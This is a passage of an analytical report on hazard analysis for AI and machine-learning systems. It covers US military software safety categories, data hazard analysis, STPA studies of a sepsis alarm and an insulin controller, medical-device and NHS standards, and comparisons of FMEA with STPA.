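| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the equipment, but an independent safeguard has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
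| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over the equipment and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A catastrophic mishap can cause death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one can cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. The index then sets the minimum amount of assurance work:

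| Index | Required work | Risk recorded if the work is not done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Run safety-specific tests | Low |
| 5 | None | – |

An index of 1 means that the design needs more analysis and testing, not that it is unacceptable. If the team leaves that work undone, the programme manager must either pay for it or prepare a formal assessment and ask the responsible authority to accept a high risk.

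### A robot with a dangerous package

*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) examines how this scheme applies to learned software. Nagy and Sivapragasam, who work at two US Navy weapons centres, presented the paper at a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. Their example is a fictional pair of walking robots that deliver hazardous packages to one person. On the final approach, a neural network takes over navigation and recognises the recipient from the side. Delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap.

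Three invented ways of releasing the package show how the index responds to an added check:

| Release arrangement | Control category | Index for a catastrophic mishap | Index if the mishap were only critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot releases the package when the network reports a match | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same, but a remote operator has 10 seconds to stop the release | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Robot cannot release the package until the operator confirms the person and separate hardware reads a coded badge | 3 | 2 | 3 |

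Giving the operator time to intervene does not change the index for a catastrophic mishap. The index improves only when the robot cannot complete the action alone and has redundant safeguards. Nagy and Sivapragasam consider category 3 the safest available for software that controls hazardous equipment or supplies safety-critical information, where a failure could be catastrophic.

An optional appendix to the standard also counts independent safeguards, but uses the count to grade the risk from a software defect found during the work. If no working interlock would stop the defect from causing a catastrophic or critical mishap, the risk is high. One remaining interlock or human action makes the risk serious, two make it medium and three make it low. A defect in the third arrangement would therefore be a medium risk, provided the operator and the badge reader are independent of the network.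 If the operator sees only the robot's camera image, with the network's match already marked on it, a misleading image could cause both the operator and the network to err.

People who supervise automation are also often ineffective, according to research cited in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022). They come to depend on the automation, become less vigilant, misunderstand what mode it is in, and lose skills through lack of practice. Uber's operator in Tempe was supposed to be a human check. The control categories depend on whether a check exists and how it is connected, not on how often the person catches an error, so a programme can improve its index by adding a supervisor who contributes little.

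### Code analysis without readable rules

The work for index 1 includes analysing the code, and the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) contains the armed services' instructions for doing so. Engineers trace each safety requirement from the hazard to the design, and then to the code that implements it. Reviewers then check whether that code performs the intended function correctly, whether its logic is as simple as possible, and whether it contains unused parts or unintended functions. Nagy and Sivapragasam add that work at this level includes a test such as modified condition/decision coverage, in which testers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

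An engineer can find the lines of code for a rule such as "release the package only if the operator has confirmed and the robot is standing still" and test both conditions. A learned function such as "recognise the recipient" has no such lines. The program that runs the network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it could pass a code review even if the network never recognised the right person. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that a team probably could not complete the index 1 work for a learned function.

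Kroll and Berzins attribute the difficulty to the lack of an explicit specification to verify the network against. They describe a partial solution, which is to set bounds and show that any behaviour the system learns within them is safe. They warn that such a proof depends on assumptions that are hard to validate.

Nagy and Sivapragasam's main advice is to reduce the software's autonomy. If a design reaches category 3, a function with a catastrophic failure drops to index 2 and no longer needs code analysis. This is good advice for the robot, because a wrong match alone could no longer release the package, but it does not make the network easier to analyse. Index 2 still requires design analysis, and their paper leaves open what analysing an architecture or design means when even the developer has a limited understanding of the network. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities also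 describe tracing requirements into code as a general step, but reserve code-level analysis for the top level.

Under the services' guide, analysts can show how much a system depends on its software by setting the software's failure probability to 1 in a quantitative fault tree. In the warehouse truck's fault tree, the detector's miss rate would rise from 1 in 100 to 1, and the probability of a joint miss would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, which is the scanner's miss rate. The result no longer depends on the detector and scanner failing independently, because the two cannot both miss a person more often than the scanner does, but it still depends on a realistic miss rate for the scanner. Designers also get no credit for a better detector. Pai's method does give them credit, but it requires evidence about how errors occur together.

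### New columns in the naval templates

The military functional hazard analysis works much like its aviation counterpart, but gives each function a control category as well as a severity. Nagy and Sivapragasam found no gap in this part of the process, since neither rating depends on whether a function is learned. They added three columns for functions that turn out to affect safety:

1. **Is the function an "AI type"?** It scores one point if developers build it from approximations, such as simulated data, instead of an accurate physical equation. It scores another if they build it from a sample of all the cases it could meet. One point is enough. The analyst then names the algorithm and, for a deep network, records whether there is enough training data and whether the developers considered simpler methods.
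2. **Does it need to be learned?** The analyst asks whether conventional code could do the job, perhaps after dividing the cases into smaller groups.
3. **Does it need to be autonomous?** The analyst records whether a person or conventional equipment could check it. If not, the record has to cover the function's expected success rate, the source and adequacy of its training data, and whether outsiders will review both.

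The score flags a wide range of software. Almost every learned function meets the second criterion, and conventional code that uses a table of simulated values could meet the first. A false alarm does little harm because it only leads to more questions. The second column may be the most valuable of the three because it can lead a team to drop the learned component before anyone has to assure it.

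The subsystem hazard analysis comes later and looks for hazards within each part of the design. Here Nagy and Sivapragasam add a column called "Focus", which groups the assurance questions by topic. One group deals with corrupted inputs. Their example is a classifier in the robots' mission planner, which uses 17 attributes of a situation to choose among five classes of planning model. For each interface that could deliver corrupted data, the analyst asks:

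- whether the corruption would create variations that the classifier needs to learn;
- whether it would change the composition of the training data, or how the team collects it;
- whether the team will consider these variations when choosing the algorithm;
- whether the training set would have to be much larger;
- whether the team could find or create enough examples;
- whether those examples would represent the real effects of the corruption.

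Suppose a weather reading sometimes arrives blank. Conventional code can reject the message, but a classifier may still return one of its five classes, so the developers have to decide before training how it should handle blank readings. The second group of questions covers how the team assembled the training data, including whether the attributes came from one source or several, and whether the training inputs match those the classifier will receive in service.

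The new questions give reviewers more to examine, but most require an explanation without giving a criterion for an acceptable answer. Nagy and Sivapragasam drew them from other research projects and from the fictional robot system. They had analysed that system's design but were still building its software. They did not compare the revised templates with the old ones, so nobody knows whether the extra columns help analysts find more hazards.

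### A hazard analysis of the training data

Carter, Chan and colleagues, most of them at the US Army's aviation and missile research centre, apply hazard analysis to the data set itself. Their paper appears in the Journal of System Safety's *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (2023). They observe that most techniques for checking data compare the amount of each attribute with the amount expected, but do not assess how dangerous a shortage would be. If a training set had few images of rain and few of snow, a count would not distinguish between the two shortages, even if only one could lead to a death.

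A data hazard, as they use the term, is a missing or faulty attribute, sample, signal or whole data source that could make the trained model contribute to a system hazard. In this report's terminology, it is a cause of a hazard, like the latent hazards in the underwater vehicle's training process.

Carter and colleagues suggest FMEA as one suitable method, applied to data instead of parts:

1. Gather the system's functional hazard assessment, the requirements on the data, and the plan for which data to collect and why.
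2. Ask how each element of the data could be missing or wrong.
3. Trace the effect to the model and on to the system's hazards.
4. Check the actual data set against the resulting list.
5. Fill the gaps, for instance with synthetic data, or add a requirement elsewhere in the system to compensate. Report any remaining gaps to the certification authority.

The team is meant to do the analysis before it identifies sources and collects data, so that the attributes most important to safety come first. But one of the inputs is a plan that already identifies sources, so a team would probably have to go through the steps at least twice.

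For their example, Carter and colleagues borrow a table from CV-HAZOP, the list of computer-vision hazards, which had grown to 1,469 entries by then. Its fields are the location of the problem, the guide word and attribute, the consequence and the risk. They propose adding the expected effect on the model and, where data exist, a probability. An invented entry for the delivery robot, whose developers have many synthetic images and only some real ones, might read:

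| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Air between the recipient and the camera |
| Guide word and attribute | "No" real rain; all rainy images are synthetic |
| Expected effect on the model | Network learns the simulator's rain and confuses similar profiles in real rain |
| Consequence | Robot offers the package to the wrong person |
| Risk | Catastrophic severity; probability unknown |
| Treatment of the gap | Collect real images in rain; until then, block release in rain |

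A record like this could partly replace the missing trace to code. Carter and colleagues intend assurance of the data and the training process to compensate for the loss of detailed software requirements and meaningful traceability. A reviewer could trace the hazard to a particular group of images and check that they exist, but could not confirm that the network learned the right thing from them. Carter and colleagues leave that to separate checks on training, such as whether the model has only memorised its examples. They also recommend statistical tests of whether the data set represents the operational design domain.

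The paper presents the method to prompt discussion and does not report applying it to a complete data set or training a model on the result. The borrowed list offers only indirect support, because Zendel and colleagues showed that hand-designed algorithms made more errors at the listed hazards but did not show that adding the missing conditions to training data makes a learned model safer. A direct test would train one model on data chosen by ordinary counts and another on the same number of images chosen with the help of the hazard analysis, then compare how often each makes a dangerous error.

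### The standard since 2012

The current version of MIL-STD-882E is Change 1, dated 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still listed it as current in June 2026. DeLuca and Vega (2024) state in a Pentagon presentation, *MIL-STD-882E*, that the change met the first-phase actions of a plan to reduce civilian harm.

The Department of Defense has been considering a larger revision since 2021, when it chartered a working group to decide whether to revise MIL-STD-882, cancel it in favour of a non-government standard, or replace parts of it. DeLuca and Vega report that technical experts identified 62 gaps and ranked them by priority. If the department keeps the standard, the Air Force is to prepare a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, in increments.

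Official guidance includes AI in system safety but does not specify a method for analysing it. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* says programmes must assess the hazards of AI and autonomous weapons within the ordinary system safety process. The Department of Defense's page *System Safety Engineering* calls it "imperative" to develop the discipline further for autonomous systems and AI, but does not describe how to analyse a learned function. Kroll and Berzins cite Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, and its AI principles, which include traceability. They describe programmes' safety arguments for AI at the time as ad hoc.

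Britain's Military Aviation Authority has reached a position close to Nagy and Sivapragasam's. In a 2025 notice, it identifies detailed software requirements and their verification as the main differences between AI and conventional software. It states that it cannot yet prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation", meaning the use of the surrounding system's design to contain the AI component's errors.

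## A sepsis warning and an insulin controller: hazard analysis of medical AI

The US military's control categories depend on whether anyone can step in before software causes harm. *From Silos to Systems*, by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, uses STPA to analyse two medical systems that differ in this respect, along with a text-to-image generator. One medical system warns doctors that a preterm infant may be developing sepsis, and a doctor decides what to do. The other sets a diabetic patient's insulin doses, and nobody checks them first. The researchers used the three cases to write PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for machine-learning developers without training in system safety.

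### An alarm that a doctor can overrule

Late-onset sepsis begins after the first week of life, when bacteria from an infant's surroundings cause an infection. Its signs resemble those of other conditions, and a blood culture gives a clear result only when the disease is well advanced. Doctors therefore often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, and these have side effects.

Van den Berg, Medina, Loohuis and colleagues built the sepsis warning model at a Dutch hospital and described it in *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model* (2023). The model uses heart rate and oxygen saturation, which the hospital already records. When Rismani and colleagues analysed the model, it was running in shadow mode, making predictions that doctors did not use.

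Rismani and colleagues carried out a separate STPA for each of three stages: data collection, model development and clinical use. One line of the analysis of clinical use runs as follows:

| Step | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|
| Losses | Infant's life or health; time; reputation of doctors and hospital; privacy; quality |
| Hazard | Doctor diagnoses sepsis too late |
| Control structure | Doctor orders blood cultures from the laboratory, and diagnoses and treats the infant; warning system sends alarms to the doctor |
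| Unsafe control action | System raises no alarm when the infant's risk is high |
| Loss scenario | Doctor takes the silence to mean low risk and delays the test |
| Requirement | Doctors order a culture on clinical signs whether or not the alarm has sounded; the display shows when sensor data are missing |

The requirement is an illustration, because the PHASE guideline stops at loss scenarios and leaves the writing of requirements out of its scope.

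A lower alarm threshold would also reduce missed cases, but it would make the model more likely to issue too many alarms, which is another unsafe control action on the list. Suppose a ward has 30 infants, the model assesses each one every hour, and 1 percent of assessments give a false alarm. That makes about 7 false alarms a day. If one infant develops sepsis every two weeks, staff will hear about 100 false alarms for each real case and may start to ignore the alarms.

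The control structure depends on hospital policy. If doctors may ignore the alarm, it is feedback to them, and they are at the top of the diagram. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm is a command, and the warning system is above the doctor. Rismani and colleagues drew both versions. Their list of 12 unsafe control actions fits the compulsory version, covering three commands that can each go wrong in four ways. In the voluntary version, the four entries about alarms would become loss scenarios.

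Both diagrams leave out nurses and parents for simplicity. This is a serious omission for a hospital ward, where a nurse may well be the first to hear an alarm and the one who silences it.

The analysis of data collection includes the easily overlooked hazard of training on features that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. An order for a blood culture, for example, would predict sepsis well in old records but would be useless for an early warning. The model's developers had already taken care to exclude such variables, and Rismani and colleagues used the developers' paper as their main source. The entry therefore shows that STPA can record this kind of hazard, but it is weak evidence that STPA would have found it.

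### A controller with nobody in between

An artificial pancreas combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller. According to Rismani and colleagues, the controllers in use do not learn. Doses come from clinical trials, which often exclude people with other illnesses and include too few from minority groups. A Canadian research project is developing a controller that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to adjust doses to each patient.

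The losses are death or injury, a lower quality of life, wasted effort and wasted money. The two hazards are that the patient receives too much or too little insulin for their needs at the time. In the control structure, the learned controller sets how much insulin the pump delivers and when, and the sensor sends the patient's glucose level to the controller. The patient gives no commands and has no direct way to tell the controller or the pump that something is wrong.

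Rismani and colleagues found 17 unsafe control actions at this stage, such as "controller sets too large a dose". This example omits the context, which could be "while earlier insulin has yet to take effect". According to one of their loss scenarios for the design stage, this could happen because developers leave an important physiological measurement out of the controller's inputs.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, one unit of insulin eventually lowers a patient's glucose by 2 millimoles per litre. The level is 10 and the target is 6, so the controller correctly gives 2 units. Fifteen minutes later the insulin has hardly begun to work and the sensor still reads 10. A controller that does not account for earlier doses gives another 2 units. The level then falls by 8 in total, to 2, which is dangerously low, even though the sensor, pump and controller have all worked as built.

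The requirement that follows is to count insulin that is still active. A conventional check in the pump could enforce it by keeping the predicted level at 4 or above:

active insulin ≤ (glucose − 4) / 2

At a reading of 10, the check allows 3 active units. It would cut the second dose to 1 unit, and the level would fall no lower than 4. But if the true level is 7 and a faulty sensor reads 10, the check still allows 3 units and the level falls to 1. Like the monitor for the electric car's battery, this check depends on the accuracy of the sensor it shares with the learned component. The 2 in the formula also varies between patients, which is the reason for using a learned controller.

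### What PHASE changes

In an early version of the paper, Rismani and colleagues concluded that STPA's steps "apply readily" to AI systems. In the revised version, they conclude that the steps need targeted adaptations, and they make three main ones.

- **Wider losses.** Besides injury and damage, analysts consider poor performance and social harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy. The guideline recommends four to six losses, and no more than ten.
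- **Changeable roles.** An AI component can be a controller or something that others control, depending on how people use it. The sepsis alarm shows why this matters.
- **Changing capabilities.** Loss scenarios include retraining, updates and wider use that outpace existing safeguards. If a hospital began using the sepsis model for full-term infants, for instance, its alarm threshold might no longer be suitable.

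Opacity is harder to deal with because developers choose the data and the network's layout but do not directly control what the model learns, and may not understand it. Rismani and colleagues treat what the model has learned as part of the controller's "process model", STPA's term for a controller's beliefs about the thing it controls. The diagram then includes the learned content, but analysts still have no way of finding out what it is. For the sepsis model, Rismani and colleagues also list an uninterpretable model or output as a hazard. In practice, analysts using PHASE examine the people, data and feedback around an opaque model, whereas those using DeepSTPA try to trace errors through its layers.

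Many entries in the analysis of the sepsis alarm concern misunderstanding, mistrust and alarm fatigue. By contrast, all the entries for the working insulin controller concern wrong doses, bad timing or faulty readings, and Rismani and colleagues found no social or ethical risks at that stage.

They attribute such differences partly to the type of model, with linear regression at the transparent end and reinforcement learning less transparent. The sepsis case is a poor example of the transparent end because its developers tried three techniques, including XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to interpret than a linear formula.

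Who acts on the output seems to explain more of the difference between the two analyses than the training method does. A regression model connected directly to a pump would need much the same analysis as the insulin controller, while a reinforcement-learning model that only suggested doses to a doctor would raise the same problems of trust and misunderstanding as the sepsis alarm. The training method matters mainly at the design stage. Only the insulin controller has a reward function, and one loss scenario is that this function gives more weight to rapid falls in glucose than to the patient's long-term health.

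### Access, time and a small pilot

Rismani and colleagues chose their cases partly because they could work closely with the development teams, but the amount of contact varied a good deal. For the sepsis alarm, the lead analyst held a preliminary meeting with the developer and a data scientist, and relied mainly on the published paper. For the insulin controller, the lead analyst worked for seven or eight months with two reinforcement-learning researchers, one of whom had developed insulin algorithms and knew the clinical setting from working with physicians. The main text describes their meetings as monthly, but the appendix calls them "bi-weekly", so they may have met at least twice as often as the main text suggests.

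They report working hours only for the text-to-image case, where each stage took the lead analyst 10 to 12 hours. At that rate, a three-stage medical analysis would take 30 to 36 hours, plus meetings. A medical device company could spare that time, but few outside analysts could get the same access.

Rismani and colleagues had four graduate students test an early draft of the guideline, presented it at workshops, and used the feedback to improve the wording. The early version of the paper says the pilot helped "validate" the guideline, which is too strong. A pilot with four students can show whether the instructions are clear, but not whether they help people find more hazards than ordinary STPA does. Testing that would require several teams to analyse the same device, preferably one with recorded incidents to compare with the hazards they find.

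The published worksheets also need checking before anyone copies them. The sepsis analysis lists a training set that complies with privacy rules as a hazard, evidently because a "not" is missing. One insulin table lists the excessive dose twice and omits the insufficient one, although the text above it is correct. Rismani and colleagues warn that a poorly conducted analysis can give outsiders false assurance.

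### From an STPA worksheet to a risk management file

A medical device reviewer would instead expect a risk management file, which ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to keep. The file includes a plan with criteria for acceptable risk. For each hazard, a reader must be able to trace the risk analysis and evaluation, the controls and the evidence that they work, and the decision on any remaining risk. Manufacturers must also judge the device's overall remaining risk and keep collecting information once the device is in use.

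The first difficulty in moving from STPA to this file is vocabulary. ISO 14971 uses "hazard" in the broad sense of a source of harm. Its term for a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to one is "hazardous situation". A hazard in STPA is usually closer to a hazardous situation. Rismani and colleagues use both definitions, the ISO one in their introduction and the STPA one in the guideline. The insulin example would translate like this:

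| STPA result | Place in the file | Entry | What the manufacturer must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Harm | Seizure, coma or death from low blood sugar | Severity class |
| Hazard | Hazardous situation | Sleeping patient has 4 units of insulin acting and needs 2 | The source of harm, here the insulin |
| Unsafe control action and loss scenario | Sequence of events | First dose has not yet taken effect; controller repeats it | Probability |
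| Requirement | Risk control | Separate limit on active insulin in the pump | Evidence that the limit works; any new risk it creates |
| None | Residual risk | Not yet decided | Judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

The largest gap is probability, which STPA does not estimate. Manufacturers often split it into the chance that the hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then causes harm. Suppose the controller makes a decision every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, and wrongly repeats a dose once in 100,000 decisions. Each patient would then receive about one repeated dose a year. If 1 in 100 of these led to severe harm, there would be about one severe injury a year for every 100 patients. When manufacturers cannot estimate the probability, ISO 14971 allows them to list the possible consequences and base their decisions on those.

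The limit required in the fourth row prevents an overdose, but it could also block a dose that the patient needs after a large meal. A control for one of the two insulin hazards can therefore contribute to the other, and the manufacturer has to assess this new risk.

Some of the PHASE results have no obvious place in the file. ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, so a doctor's lost reputation does not count, and a privacy breach counts only if it leads to such harm. Wasted time matters if it delays treatment. Development decisions, such as how to label an infant's records, enter the file as causes in a sequence of events. To include them, someone has to show how a mislabelled record could lead to a weaker model, then a missed alarm, and then late treatment for an infant.

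### Guidance for learned devices

ISO 14971 covers all medical devices but does not deal specifically with trained models. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, filled part of this gap with a consensus report in 2022. According to MedTech Intelligence, the report was the first AI-related guidance to receive this kind of recognition from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). AAMI and the British standards body BSI turned the report into a joint guide, *Application of ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (AAMI 34971, 2023).

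An international successor, ISO/TS 24971-2, followed in June 2026. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) describes it as building on the AAMI guide and adding machine-learning considerations to the clauses of ISO 14971, without creating a new process. Its topics include training data, bias, explainability, autonomy, model drift and continuous learning, according to BSI's *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2*. A manufacturer of the sepsis alarm could use these topics as prompts, much as a HAZOP team uses guide words. For drift, the team might ask what happens when the hospital replaces its heart-rate monitors.

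The new guidance does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026). It would cover both of the systems that Rismani and colleagues analysed, but not a device that writes clinical summaries with a language model.

In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA asks for a risk management file with a plan and a risk assessment that cover the device's whole life cycle, including installation risks (law firm DLA Piper, 2025). The FDA recommends that the risk assessment include the considerations in AAMI's consensus report, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*.

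The draft would split an STPA record between parts of the application. Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* reproduces the FDA's table showing where each item belongs. The risk assessment goes into the risk management file, while the user interface and the management of development data go into the software description. The sepsis analysis connects these three items, because a mislabelled record can weaken the model and a confusing display can lead a doctor to misread its output. Without cross-references, a reviewer could approve each part separately and miss the connection.

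The FDA's separate guidance on retraining, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is already final. Manufacturers can describe planned changes in advance, along with how they will test them and what risks the changes might create. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make those changes without a new application each time. This suits annual retraining of the sepsis model on recent data. A plan can only cover changes that someone has described, so it does not help when the changes in capability that PHASE is meant to catch are unexpected.

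| Document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | 2019 edition in force |
| AAMI 34971 | Published in 2023; BSI listed it as current in June 2026 |
| ISO/TS 24971-2 | Published in June 2026 as guidance; does not change the requirements of ISO 14971 |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled device software | Draft from January 2025; the final version is on the "B-list" of an FDA agenda, for topics of lower priority |
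| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final version from August 2025 |
| DCB0129 | Version 4.2 from 2018 in force; under review |

### The hazard log in England's health service

The last document in the table, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers of health software for England's National Health Service (NHS). A companion standard, DCB0160, applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use the software. Under DCB0129, a manufacturer appoints a clinical safety officer and prepares a clinical risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report containing the argument that the product is safe enough for its intended use.

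NHS England's *Clinical Safety* page requires suppliers to keep a hazard log that tracks each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. For a learned component, the version control or timestamps would let a reader check which model a test result belongs to, if the log also records the model's version.

More people can see this record than an ISO 14971 file. The NHS's AI and Digital Regulations Service explains that manufacturers may keep their ISO 14971 documents private and need only disclose the residual risks, for instance in the instructions for use. They must share the DCB0129 safety case report with the organisation that deploys the product. If an English hospital adopted the sepsis alarm, the report would help with the hospital's own analysis under DCB0160, which should include the decision whether to make the alarm compulsory.

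AI note-taking tools, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology, are a current test of the system. They listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, typically with a language model. An invented entry in the hazard log for one might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Patient's record lacks a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned |
| Possible causes | Software mishears the word; language model leaves the remark out of its summary; doctor approves the note without reading it |
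| Possible harm | Another doctor prescribes penicillin; fatal allergic reaction |
| Existing control | Doctor must approve every note |
| Initial risk | Death possible; likelihood to be rated |
| Additional control | Separate box for allergies and doses, which the doctor must confirm |
| Evidence | Test on recorded consultations with model version 3.1; not yet complete |
| Residual risk | To be rated after the test |
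| Status | Open |

Even the initial risk is open to interpretation. Suppose the tool omits an allergy from 1 note in 500, and doctors notice four out of five of these omissions. A doctor with 7,500 consultations a year would receive 15 faulty drafts and approve 3 of them. One supplier might base the initial risk on the 15 drafts, and another on the 3 that remain after the existing control. Safehand, which trains people to apply the standards, reports in its *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2026) that users interpret "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in the NHS template in many different ways. A hospital that compares two suppliers' logs could therefore conclude that one tool is safer when the suppliers have only recorded the risk differently.

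The lower figure also depends on how carefully doctors read. If they come to trust the tool and notice only one omission in five, 12 faulty notes a year will enter patients' records, even though the log still lists the same control.

NHS England acknowledges in *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that the current versions do not adequately address the risks of some technologies, including AI and ambient voice technology. All 11 focus groups it held in 2025 wanted the standards to remain mandatory and identified gaps, including the governance of AI. The new international guidance, ISO/TS 24971-2, excludes language-model tools, so it does not fill this gap for them either.

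The legal force of the standards is also changing. The NHS's guide for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, calls compliance "legally required", but NHS England says only that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the present versions. Since July 2025 the law has allowed new information standards to carry a duty to comply, and since February 2026 it has allowed that duty to extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future revisions to use these powers. Its consultation closed on 11 September 2026, and it plans to publish a summary of the responses and a proposed approach to the revision. Some new templates and guidance may appear quickly, but it expects other changes to take longer.

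## A text-to-image generator analysed twice: how methods and analysts compare

The hazard log for a medical note-taking tool can depend on how its supplier reads the NHS template. It can also depend on the analysts' choice of method, and the simplest way to see how much is to apply two methods to one product. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, did this with FMEA and STPA for text-to-image software, which produces pictures from written descriptions. They left both methods unchanged, to see whether techniques designed for accidents would also bring social harms to light. (The generator later became the third case behind the PHASE guideline.)

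### Six analyses of one product

The team first gathered information through workshops with fifteen artists from six countries and one-hour interviews with eight people who built, evaluated or managed text-to-image models. The lead author then carried out an FMEA and an STPA for each of three parts of the process, and three co-authors commented on the drafts. Each of the six analyses took 10 to 12 hours, for a total of 60 to 72 hours.

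| Scope | What it covered | FMEA: failure modes | STPA: unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Six steps that filter source data into a training set | 22 | 22 |
| Product integration | Prompt filter, image model and image filter | 14 | 16 |
| Use | Filmmaker preparing a video for a client | 11 | 9 |
| Total | | 47 | 47 |

The two methods happened to produce the same number of entries, but the entries differ. In the FMEA of data processing, the analyst asked how each filter could let too much through, remove too much or stop working. One result new to the researchers was that a filter for non-English text could remove new English words that particular social groups use. Artists from those groups might then be unable to get the pictures they describe.

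The same problem came up in the STPA, along with others that involved no faulty filter. The team responsible for ethical requirements might send them to the product team too late. In the integration scope, the product team received no feedback from the image filter and so might set the wrong limits on the model. Late delivery of requirements does not fit an FMEA whose rows are filtering steps, but an analyst who had listed "agree the requirements" as a step could have recorded it. The difference is therefore partly due to how the analysis team set up the FMEA.

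Rismani and colleagues credit FMEA with thorough coverage of individual steps, but they name nothing that FMEA found and STPA missed, and they do not count how many entries appear in both lists. They did use the same product for both analyses, unlike DeepSTPA's designers in their own comparison. But one person led both analyses using the same notes, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other.

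### What the boundaries left out

The scope changed the results more than the method did. Analysts have to examine the data filters to learn which words were removed, and the filmmaker's work to learn that a client briefs the filmmaker too late. The team also narrowed the work within each scope, covering four of six control actions in their STPA of data processing and three of seven steps in their FMEA of use.

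The data-processing scope starts with source data already chosen and leaves out how it was obtained, so artists' complaints that developers train models on their work fall outside all six analyses. The team's STPA considered six losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. Loss of income is not among them, although the paper cites fears about artists' livelihoods. More careful work with either method would not have filled this gap, because STPA traces hazards only to the listed losses and FMEA examines only the listed steps.

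The team also excluded the design of the model, which they found hard to divide into components or draw as a control structure.

### First impressions from 30 practitioners

Several of the same researchers had already interviewed people in the industry about both methods for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022). Between June and August 2022, they spoke to 30 practitioners at six companies: 11 researchers, nine advisers, eight managers and two engineers, all with experience of assessing the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the participant for ten minutes.

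Participants welcomed the structure, since their own assessments varied from project to project. Many already knew processes similar to FMEA, but they noticed that FMEA offers no systematic way to think about how people interact with the system. They liked that STPA starts with stakeholders and losses, though some thought that control loops would misrepresent social relationships.

Both methods were difficult to apply to the model itself. One researcher explained that a large model's functions have no clear boundaries, so an analyst cannot easily list them. Participants also questioned how either method would work for a system with many uses or no defined use, such as a large language model.

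Participants' main practical objection was that the methods fit poorly with company culture. Product teams earn recognition for launches, and one product manager described the methods as "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Participants also wanted concrete evidence of STPA's benefits before investing in it. Rismani and colleagues add that neither method can determine whether a product should exist. For example, an analysis might make software that classifies people by gender slightly safer, but the objection to automating that judgement would remain.

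These interviews are good evidence of what would discourage companies from adopting the methods. They provide little evidence of how well the methods work, because the participants had no background in safety engineering and did not carry out an analysis.

### Twenty-one students and three methods

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) gives a more direct comparison, on conventional software. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The groups had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, then agreed on a list of software safety requirements.

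| Method | Mean share of all requirements listed | Mean share of requirement types | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 0.231 | 0.40 | 88 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.63 | 94 |
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 |

STPA was the most thorough method and the slowest. It took 23 percent longer than FMEA but yielded about 36 percent more requirements, so it was no slower per requirement. The STPA groups used almost all of their two hours, so with more time they might have taken longer and listed more requirements.

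The 21 students produced only nine group lists, three for each method, so the sample is smaller than the number of students suggests. The figures for types of requirement may also be biased towards STPA, because one of the two schemes that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner used to classify the requirements came from Leveson, who developed STPA.

They call the first column "recall", which normally means the share of true items that a search finds. Here it has a different denominator:

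recall of a method = requirements listed with that method / requirements listed with all three methods

The three means add up to 1, so each is a method's share of the combined output. If all three groups overlooked the hazard of a coat caught in a train door, none of their scores would change. A group could also raise its score by splitting one requirement into two. In the experiment, STPA helped students write longer and somewhat more varied lists, but the share of real hazards they found remains unknown.

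### Comparing a list with incidents

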